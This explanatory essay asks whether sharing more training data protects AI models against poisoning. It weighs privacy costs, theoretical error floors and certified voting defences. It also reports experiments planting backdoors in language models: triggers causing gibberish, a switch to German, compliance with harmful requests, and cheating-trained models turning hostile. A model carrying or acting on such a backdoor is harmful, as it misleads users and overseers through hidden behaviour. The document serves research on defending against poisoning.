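# Does sharing more data protect AI from poisoned and false data, and what does it cost in privacy?

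## What is the claim that sharing data makes AI more robust?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a spam filter, a programmer collects thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match those labels as often as possible. The finished model can then sort new mail. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in a similar way from far more text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. The American National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand warn in *AI Data Security* (2025) that an attacker who can change the data can change the model's behaviour, because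 the model learns that behaviour from the data.

One proposed defense against poisoned and false data is to use more data and share it more freely. Supporters argue that good records outweigh bad ones, that sources can be checked against one another, and that a system trained on a broader range of data is harder to fool. Opponents reply that freer sharing also lets attackers contribute data, and that it exposes the people the data describes. Both sides use "bad data", "sharing" and "privacy" to mean several different things, so these terms need to be defined before the argument can be settled.

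### How bad data does harm

Bad data can reach a model while it is learning or after it has finished, and somebody may or may not have planted it.

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of manipulated records in a model's training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes an attack on the email filter SpamBayes in which the attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. After training on those messages labelled as spam, the filter starts giving legitimate mail high spam scores. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Backdoors are harder to notice. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, and ordinary testing would miss the fault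 because it wouldn't include signs with the sticker.

False content, meaning untrue statements, can arise without an attacker. Web pages go out of date, encyclopaedia editors make mistakes, and a data supplier switches a column from miles to kilometres without telling anyone. A model trained on such an error may reproduce it just as it would a lie. As a rough way to tell accident from attack in a running system, the NSA and its partners say that a slow decline in accuracy suggests the training data no longer matches the world, while an abrupt change suggests tampering.

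An AI system trained on clean data can still go wrong because of what people feed it later. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs. False documents can also cause errors, since many chatbots now look up documents when they answer. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that this keeps their answers current without costly retraining. If one of those documents is false, the answer may be false as well.

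### What people mean by sharing

The loosest arrangement is open collection, which means gathering training data from places where almost anyone can publish, mainly the web. Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers start from, held over 300 billion pages in early 2026, according to the OECD's *Rethinking AI data*. For most of those pages, the collector has no agreement with the author and doesn't know who the author is.

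Pooled data comes from known contributors. In the simplest form of pooling, several hospitals might copy their patient records into one database, and whoever runs the database can see every record.

Federated learning trains one model across many contributors, who send model updates and keep their raw data. *Federated Optimization* (2016), an early description of the idea, focused on mobile phones. A server sends the current model to a group of phones, and each phone trains it a little on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting change in the parameters. The server averages these changes into a new model and starts the next round. It often uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets it see only the sum of the updates. An update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less. Google has used federated learning to train next-word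 prediction for its phone keyboard, and groups of hospitals and banks have built similar systems for medical records and fraud detection, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Their own new system at Google goes beyond the original meaning of the term, because phones upload encrypted training data. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt it, inside protected hardware on Google's servers. Under Google's current definition, contributors must control who uses their data and how, but the data can leave their devices.

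Banks and security firms also exchange warnings about threats, such as the email addresses behind a phishing campaign or the internet addresses an attack came from. Much of this material goes straight into running systems as input and is never used to train a model, so a false warning does its damage in those systems.

The OECD's *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* (2025) ranks data-sharing arrangements by openness, from conditional access for authorised users, through access for everyone on equal terms, to open data that anyone may use free of charge for any purpose. This ranking is based on who may take data out, but the risk of poisoning depends on who may put data in, which can be a different group. For example, a statistics office can publish a table that anyone can read but only its own staff can edit. A consortium of banks can deny outsiders access to its pooled data and still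 have a dishonest member who could poison it.

### What the collector sees and what the model reveals

Google's *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), an account of the company's phone keyboard, distinguishes the two meanings of privacy in this field. Data minimisation means collecting only what the computation needs, combining it early, discarding it soon and limiting who can access it. Data anonymisation means that the result reveals nothing unique to any individual. A system can achieve minimisation without anonymisation. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even if cryptography hides every record throughout training, people who query the finished model may still extract information about those records.

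One such attack is membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model to work out whether a given record was in its training data. The simplest version relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Differential privacy is a guarantee against this kind of leak, and it has an exact definition. Take a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into a result, such as a statistic or a trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

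Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

This means changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0 the result does not depend on the data, and the guarantee weakens as ε grows. A common relaxed version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose a clinic asks visitors whether they have a certain illness, and each visitor secretly flips a coin before answering. If it lands heads, the visitor tells the truth. If it lands tails, the visitor flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A visitor with the illness says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a visitor without it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. The clinic cannot be sure that any one visitor who says "yes" is ill, but it can estimate the share of all visitors who are. If 35 per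 cent say "yes", it subtracts the 25 per cent that coin flips alone would produce, doubles the remainder, and estimates that 20 per cent are ill.

In local differential privacy, as here, the visitors add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust the clinic. In the central version, a trusted collector gathers true answers and adds noise to the result, which takes much less noise for the same ε. Organisations often accept a far larger ε than the clinic's. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of more than 300 million in the formula. Vassilev and colleagues note that such figures describe a worst case and that people's actual privacy is hard to estimate.

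### Three arguments for sharing

The argument that sharing data protects AI rests on dilution, cross-checking and coverage. The NSA and its partners recommend all three in one document, but as separate remedies for particular risks, and they do not call for free data flows. Advocates of free data flows tend to rely on coverage and cross-checking.

Dilution means adding clean, unmanipulated data to lower the poison fraction, the share of the training data that is poisoned. If a dataset of 100,000 records contains 1,000 poisoned ones, the fraction is 1 per cent. Adding 900,000 clean records lowers it to 0.1 per cent, but the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned records, is still 1,000. The agencies advise developers to "outnumber" the poison so that the model "forgets" it, but they say this works only during training and only if there are few poisoned examples. They suggest getting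 the extra records through augmentation, which means making slightly altered copies of records the developer already holds. Augmentation involves no sharing, but shared data can be a further source of clean records.

Constantin and colleagues, writing for the French research institute Inria, give a reason to think that shared data could be of good quality. Companies and public bodies keep most of the world's digital content in closed databases, which are usually governed more strictly than the web, and this limits the risk of inaccuracy, disinformation and poisoning. This is an argument for sharing better data, and only secondarily for sharing more of it. Dilution in the strict sense also requires the harm to depend on the fraction of records that are poisoned. If the harm depends on the number of poisoned records instead, the extra 900,000 records do little to reduce it.

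Cross-checking relies on agreement. The NSA and its partners suggest that a developer using web data might trust an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. They also propose training several distinct models and having them vote, so that the majority can outvote a few poisoned ones. Both methods need independent sources. If a hundred websites copied the same poisoned original, it would pass the test.

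The most active advocates of this argument work in computer security. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor and practising lawyer, made the case in May 2026 in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* (Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is good at finding flaws in software). He argues that an attack in progress is hard to pick out from other activity, and that defenders find it by comparing observations from many places. In a model that he and co-authors published in 2024, halving the number of sensors more than doubled the average time to detect an attack. Swire says defenders who share information on cyberattacks and fraud can therefore respond "more quickly and accurately" than those with a partial view. He also quotes Microsoft, which blocks about 1.6 million fake or automated sign-up attempts an hour and considers it essential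 to combine diverse data sources to spot patterns of abuse.

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, examined the standard list of security controls that organisations follow and concluded that limits on cross-border transfers would harm 13 of 14 key controls. All this concerns defending networks and accounts, and it is relevant to AI where the tool that detects attacks is itself a learned model. In a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Columbia SIPA students (2023) argue that defenders who cannot combine data at scale cannot build advanced AI tools to analyse it. They looked for an actual incident in which rules on keeping data within a country had undermined cyber defences and found none, though they describe two cases of potential harm.

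The coverage argument is that a model performs worst on the kinds of cases least represented in its training data. A malware detector is unreliable on a new family of malware, as is a diagnostic model on a kind of patient missing from its training data. The NSA and its partners therefore tell developers to look for edge cases, make training data representative, and widen its coverage of real-world situations.

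The usual argument in trade and data policy is that sharing data makes AI more robust. Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023), of the United Nations University, write in *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* that cross-border flows open up "vast and diverse datasets, essential for training robust and accurate AI models". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* says the best-performing AI systems need borderless access to data. Hung Tran, writing for the Policy Center for the New South in February 2026, worries that as national data rules diverge, data will fragment along borders and the quality of training data will suffer. "Robust" in this literature mostly describes a model that works for more people in more places. The claim that such a model also withstands someone trying to fool it is a separate one, and these advocates move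 rather easily from the first claim to the second.

### Attackers and exposure

Ordinary computer security keeps strangers out with firewalls and passwords, but people who build datasets often "invite the outside world in", as Goldblum and colleagues put it, because models need more data than trusted staff could write or check. Each new source gives attackers another way to add bad data, so a dataset that grows through open collection may gain poisoned records as fast as clean ones. An attack may also need only a fixed number of bad documents, however many clean ones are added. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used about 250 to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. The NSA and its partners advise adding data, but they also tell organisations that can't check web-crawled datasets to avoid them until there are better ways to establish trust. Marwala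 and colleagues concede that malware crosses borders as freely as data does. Pooling data only among known members reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a dishonest participant in federated learning controls the data on its own device and the update it sends.

The other objection is about the privacy of the people in the data. Constantin and colleagues report that researchers who searched CommonPool, a large collection of images from the web, found identity documents, CVs and details of people's religion and sexual orientation, some of it about children. Warnings about threats contain personal data too. Swire himself lists usernames, email addresses and internet addresses among the things defenders need to exchange. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, such material can be difficult or impossible to remove once it is in a model, and models have re-identified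 individuals even after training on data without names.

Critics of free-flow policy also object to who gets to decide how data is governed. The South Centre's *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026) argues that recent trade agreements, especially those modelled on the pact between the United States, Mexico and Canada, restrict governments' power to regulate data that crosses their borders or to require local storage, including to protect privacy. Both sides could accept the OECD's principle that data should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary.

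Protecting contributors' privacy can make poisoning attacks harder to stop. Secure aggregation hides each contributor's update from the server, and Goldblum and colleagues note that the server then cannot screen the updates for poison. They write that differential privacy can help or hurt, because it limits how much a few records, including poisoned ones, can change a model, but the noise it adds can also hide an attack.

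## Does a larger dataset dilute bad records in theory?

In theory, adding data protects a model if it lowers the fraction of records that are poisoned, but does little if the poison grows in proportion to the clean data. How low the fraction has to go depends on the task and on what the attacker wants. The relevant theorems mostly concern classification, in which a learner receives N labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new, clean example. If the training examples are clean and one of the candidate rules fits them perfectly, the error normally approaches zero as N grows, but with poison it may not. The theorems treat the data as a single pool, with no record of who supplied each example.

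### A floor that more data cannot lower

How much damage an attacker can do depends partly on how the corrupted records are chosen. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two standard models. Under malicious noise, the attacker gains control of each record with probability α and may replace it with anything. A labelling service that assigns tasks at random and has a few dishonest workers roughly fits this model. Under nasty noise, the attacker reads the whole clean dataset, then picks which records to corrupt, up to about a fraction α of them. An intruder with access to the full database could do this, and could overwrite every example of some rare but important case.

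Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1993 that when malicious noise corrupts records at a rate α, no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1−α). In 2002 Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz showed that the limit under nasty noise is 2α. With 5 per cent of records corrupted, these limits are about 5.3 and 10 per cent. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) points out that both hold for a dataset of any size. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains that, by Kearns and Li's theorem, a learner that must keep its error below ε cannot tolerate malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1+ε) or more. To keep the error below 1 per cent, the share of poisoned records must therefore be below about 0.99 per cent.

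The floors exist because an attacker can make the data look the same in two different cases. Suppose a newsletter makes up 10 per cent of a company's mail, and a nasty attacker can corrupt 5 per cent of the records. The newsletter could be spam or legitimate. In either case the attacker changes the label on half of the copies, so the learner sees an even split. Whichever label the learner chooses, it will be wrong about every copy in one of the two cases, which gives an error of 10 per cent, or 2α. A dataset a thousand times larger would show the same even split if the attacker could still corrupt 5 per cent of it.

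Under malicious noise, the attacker cannot choose which records to overwrite, so they have to outnumber the true copies with false ones. If the newsletter makes up a share p of clean mail, true copies make up (1−α)p of the pool, and the attacker's false copies can make up as much as α. The two shares are equal when p = α/(1−α), which is Kearns and Li's floor.

These floors assume a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input. A rule that tosses a coin whenever the newsletter arrives is wrong only half the time in either world. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that learners using such randomised rules can halve the floor under malicious noise and lower the one under nasty noise from 2α to 1.5α. The nasty-noise floor drops further, to α, if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs, so clean unlabelled data is worth sharing even where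 the labels are suspect. No learner can go lower than this, even with unlimited data.

All of these floors shrink roughly in proportion to α, so dilution lowers them. Given enough data and computing time, a learner can get close to the classic floors just by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. Knowing which contributor supplied each record can change these results, but that information is lost when the records are merged into one pool.

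### When a bigger, dirtier pool is worth joining

An organisation with a small clean dataset may have to decide whether to replace it with a larger pool that contains some bad records. Suppose it wants to estimate an average from values with a variance of 1. With N clean records, the random error of the average is about 1/√N. If a fraction α of the records is bad, and each bad value is off by at most about 1, the bad records can shift the average by about α. Ignoring constants, the total error is about 1/√N + α.

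| Dataset | Random error | Shift from bad records | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, all clean | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 records, 5% bad | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 100,000 records, 1% bad | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The larger pool is better with 1 per cent bad records and worse with 5 per cent. The two pools break even at just under 2.9 per cent, where the shift from bad records equals the reduction in random error (0.0316 − 0.0032 = 0.0284).

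Making the pool larger barely moves this point. Even an infinite pool, which has no random error, beats the 1,000 clean records only if less than 3.2 per cent of it is bad. An organisation with 10,000 clean records has an error of 0.01, so it benefits only if less than 1 per cent of the pool is bad, however large the pool is. Joining a pool that contains bad records therefore makes most sense for those with little clean data of their own.

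How well averaging dilutes bad records also depends on how extreme their values can be. A single record with a value of one billion would shift the average of 100,000 records by 10,000. Whoever runs the pool has to cap the values or use a statistic that is less sensitive to extremes, such as the median.

### A fixed number of poisoned records

So far, the fraction of poisoned records has stayed the same as the dataset grew. If the number of poisoned records stays fixed instead, that fraction shrinks as clean records are added, and the lower bounds on average error fall towards zero.

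A low average error can hide a targeted attack, however. An attacker may want just one loan application approved, or one stop sign misread. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved that against an attacker who knows the target, the best achievable error is on the order of d × α, where α is the poisoned share of the dataset. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the candidate rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. In a task made up of 100 unrelated questions, for example, each question gets about a hundredth of the records, and the attacker can aim all the poisoned records at one question. Poison that makes up 0.1 per cent of the dataset then makes up about 10 per cent of the records that bear on the target.

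That result assumes that some candidate rule fits the clean data perfectly, which may not be true if, for instance, the labels are noisy. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) found that when no rule fits perfectly, poison can add an error on the order of √(dα). This is worse because the square root of a small number is larger than the number. For example, if dα is 1 per cent, its square root is 10 per cent.

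A larger dataset dilutes a fixed number of poisoned records. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, showed that learning remains possible, even against targeted attacks, as long as the number of poisoned records grows more slowly than the dataset. If it grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker may be able to push the error on targeted inputs close to 100 per cent.

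### How much data is enough?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how much poison a dataset can tolerate. They conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to reliably label a given input, such as a particular email, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. The attacker in this model knows how clean data is distributed and can delete examples as well as insert them.

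The limit on poisoned examples is about 1/n of the dataset, whatever its size. If n is 1,000, a dataset of 100,000 examples tolerates about 100 poisoned ones, and a dataset of 10 million tolerates about 10,000. An attacker with 250 poisoned examples might therefore succeed against the smaller dataset and fail against the larger one.

Intuitively, a learner needs n good examples to learn the task at all. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random batch of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner cannot reliably draw a clean batch. Kearns and Li had already found a similar pattern. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), they showed how to convert an efficient learner that needs s clean examples into one that withstands a poison fraction of roughly log(s)/s.

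Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a task that requires pure memorisation. The task is like learning a telephone directory with m names, where no entry gives any clue about another. Each training example shows one random name with its number. To learn a person's number, the learner has to see that person's entry, which takes on the order of m examples, so n is about m. A dataset of N examples shows each entry about N/m times, and an attacker who falsifies every copy of one entry leaves the learner with no correct information about that number. With 10,000 names and a million examples, changing about 100 examples, or 0.01 per cent of the dataset, is enough to erase one person's number.

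Wang and colleagues offer an argument for the conjecture that applies to tasks in general. Suppose two possible worlds call for different answers, and the data they produce differs by a share δ. Telling the worlds apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing about δN of N examples. If on the order of 1/δ examples were always enough to tell them apart, the conjecture would follow.

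When data are noisy, the formula can greatly underestimate how many falsified records it takes to cause a wrong answer. Suppose a coin lands heads either 51 or 49 per cent of the time. Finding out which, with good confidence, takes about 10,000 tosses. For a record of a million tosses, the formula gives a limit on the order of 100 falsified ones. Yet simply counting the heads gives the right answer until the attacker has falsified nearly 10,000.

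Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the formula can overstate the power of attackers who only insert records and only want to raise the overall error. They add that people usually don't know n for a real task. The conjecture is therefore more useful for showing how tolerance scales with data than for certifying that a particular dataset is safe.

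### Training many models and taking a vote

A defence can come close to the N/n limit by training many models on separate parts of the data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in four steps:

1. Divide the records into k parts, using a fixed calculation on each record's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. An attacker who inserts new records cannot move the existing ones to other parts.
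2. Train one model on each part, fixing the order of the records and the random settings so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.
4. Count the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Inserting or deleting one record changes one part, and so at most one vote. A switched vote narrows the gap by two at most, so the answer will survive a number of changes equal to about half the gap.

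For example, suppose 50 models classify a road sign, and 35 vote for "stop" and 12 for "speed limit". The gap is 23, so no attacker can change the answer by inserting or deleting 11 or fewer records. Researchers call the defence certified because this holds for every attack of that size. The answer may still be wrong, because the certificate covers only its stability.

If each model needs n records to be right most of the time, a dataset of N records is enough for N/n models. If nearly all of them vote correctly, the majority vote stays correct after close to N/(2n) changes to the data, which is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. Doubling the amount of clean data doubles the number of models, and so doubles the number of changes the vote can withstand.

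The method reduces accuracy because each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column below shows how many insertions or deletions the defence could withstand on at least half of the test images while still labelling them correctly.

| Training data | Number of parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
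|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy to learn, so 50 examples per model are enough for a useful vote. Photographs are harder, and even the 50-part version, which withstands nine changes, is about 20 points less accurate than a single ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10, which gets more than 90 per cent right. Splitting the data further weakens the models so much that the protection shrinks as well.

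If the attacker can change only labels, the result is far better, because every model can then train on all the images without their labels and use only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version kept 89 per cent accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels.

Using data more efficiently also helps, because it lowers n. Wang and colleagues trained the models on altered copies of their images, a form of the augmentation that the NSA and its partners recommend. At similar accuracy, this doubled the number of changes that the defence withstood on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German road signs. Better training methods can thus provide some of the protection that supporters of sharing expect from more data. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) found a smaller gain from overlapping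 the parts in a planned way, which increased the share of test images certified by up to about 5 percentage points.

Training many models on separate parts of a dataset need not take longer than training one model. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained narrower networks on separate parts of a collection of 1.28 million images. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large network. But labelling 50,000 test images took longer, 119 seconds instead of 15, because every model had to process every image.

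### Certified defences in 2026

Recent work has strengthened the guarantees and extended them to new kinds of data. The original proof assumes the worst case, in which one changed label flips a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, a group of models trained on ten parts of the data was guaranteed to withstand up to 26.5 per cent more changed labels with this calculation than a group trained on 1,000 parts without it. This reduces the need to split the data into tiny parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to linked data, such as social networks, where an attacker may forge connections as well as labels.

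Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They took 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing the right software tool for a request, divided them into 500 parts, and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the set, to make the group of models choose a different tool. The group chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the copies in parallel would remove the delay.

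This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining text would reach every copy. Extending the guarantee to that text would require pretraining hundreds of separate models, each on a fraction of the data, and each would probably be much weaker than a model trained on all of it.

### Why ordinary training has no such guarantee

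Developers normally train one model on all the data, so every record can influence every parameter. No general proof limits how far one record can move one answer, unless the developer adds a safeguard such as differential privacy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can calculate an exact limit for a single network, but only for changed labels and an idealised network of infinite width. The classic method of choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records doesn't solve the problem either. Blanc and colleagues note that searching through all the candidate rules usually takes far too long.

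Without a guarantee, the damage varies widely between datasets. Suya and colleagues attacked simple, undefended linear classifiers, adding poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. On two pairs of handwritten digits, the error rose by less than 4 percentage points. On Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters, it rose by more than 30 points, several times the 6 per cent that the 2α formula gives. Suya and colleagues traced much of the difference to how clearly the classes separate and how extreme a poisoned record can be, neither of which improves just because the dataset grows.

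## What happens in experiments when clean data is added to poison?

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee protection against poison, so researchers have to measure the damage in experiments. Models trained on a lower fraction of poisoned data lose less average quality. Adding clean data is much less effective against a backdoor, and in some conditions it makes the backdoor stronger.

### 250 poisoned documents at every size

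Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, 0.1 per cent in one study. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe because an attacker would need so many documents. These models train on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1 per cent of 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 typical poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean text grew.

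The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. For each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

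The backdoor succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

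Models of the same size learned the backdoor whether they were trained on half or double the usual amount of text, a fourfold difference in clean data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution, but that can't explain the result when model size stayed the same.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison fraction from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. They also tested copies of Pythia from three points in its original training. The last copy had seen four times as much clean text as the first, but all three learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned examples.

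Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the language switch work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

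The figure of 250 applies to one backdoor and one way of training. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90 in a dataset of the same size. The backdoors were also simple, and a more complicated behaviour might take more examples. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens, tens of times more than the largest run here, so applying the result to their models is an extrapolation, though it fits an earlier study by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, which found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

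### What later clean training removes

Clean data helped more when it came after the poison. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at the start. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the last.

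Fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples after all the poison brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, whereas shuffling the same number in with the poison had given almost no protection. A developer with limited trusted data may therefore get more protection from it by training on it last.

Training on examples that targeted the bad behaviour worked even faster. The researchers fine-tuned the GPT-3.5 models that switched to German on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent. For the backdoored Pythia model, the rate fell to nearly zero after 2,000 examples. But a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know which behaviour to target, as the researchers did.

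Both experiments used simplified versions of the safety training that commercial models go through. It remains unclear whether a backdoor from pretraining survives commercial safety training, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In some cases a backdoor appears only because of the clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with an effect called subliminal learning. A language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait, as long as both models started from the same parameters.

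The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to reply only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were pure lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

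Longer training does not explain the change, because a copy trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture required, still gave no German answers. More poison doesn't explain it either, since 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poison fraction, the backdoor was strongest at 30 per cent poison, where 59 per cent of answers were in German, and it was absent when all the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs also showed a rise and fall, but only 37 per cent of answers were in German at 30 per cent poison, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

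The effect also occurred without subliminal learning:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking model | 100,000 ordinary number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 requests answered with obsolete bird names | 20,000 answered with current bird names | Answers in the style of the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
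| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Honest answers to similar tasks | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 7% | 16% |
| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 | Patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 read as 7 | 10% | 61% |

In the cheating experiment, the dataset stayed the same size, so the mixture had only a fifth as much poison as the poison-only set, yet it did more harm. The bird figures are probably too high. Another language model classified the style of the answers, and a person who checked 220 that it had marked as 19th-century agreed with only 55.5 per cent of those labels.

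The digit experiment helps reconcile these results with those of Souly and colleagues. On the digits 0 to 4, which the poison had targeted, the patch almost always produced a 7, with or without clean data. Clean data changed only whether the patch also worked on the unpoisoned digits. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoors on the same kind of input as the poison and found that clean data made little difference. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested whether a trigger carried over to a new kind of input, and there clean data made it far more effective.

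### Why contrast teaches the trigger

In the poisoned lists, the German-speaking model's influence always appears with both the number task and the name Michael, so a student model can link the influence to either one. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression, a formula that divides the influence between the two.

Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, T the part that the student attributes to the task, and M the part it attributes to the name. There are p poisoned examples and n clean ones. The number q says how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the name. The student settles on the values of T and M that make this sum as small as possible:

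p(θ − T − M)² + qnT² + aT² + cM²

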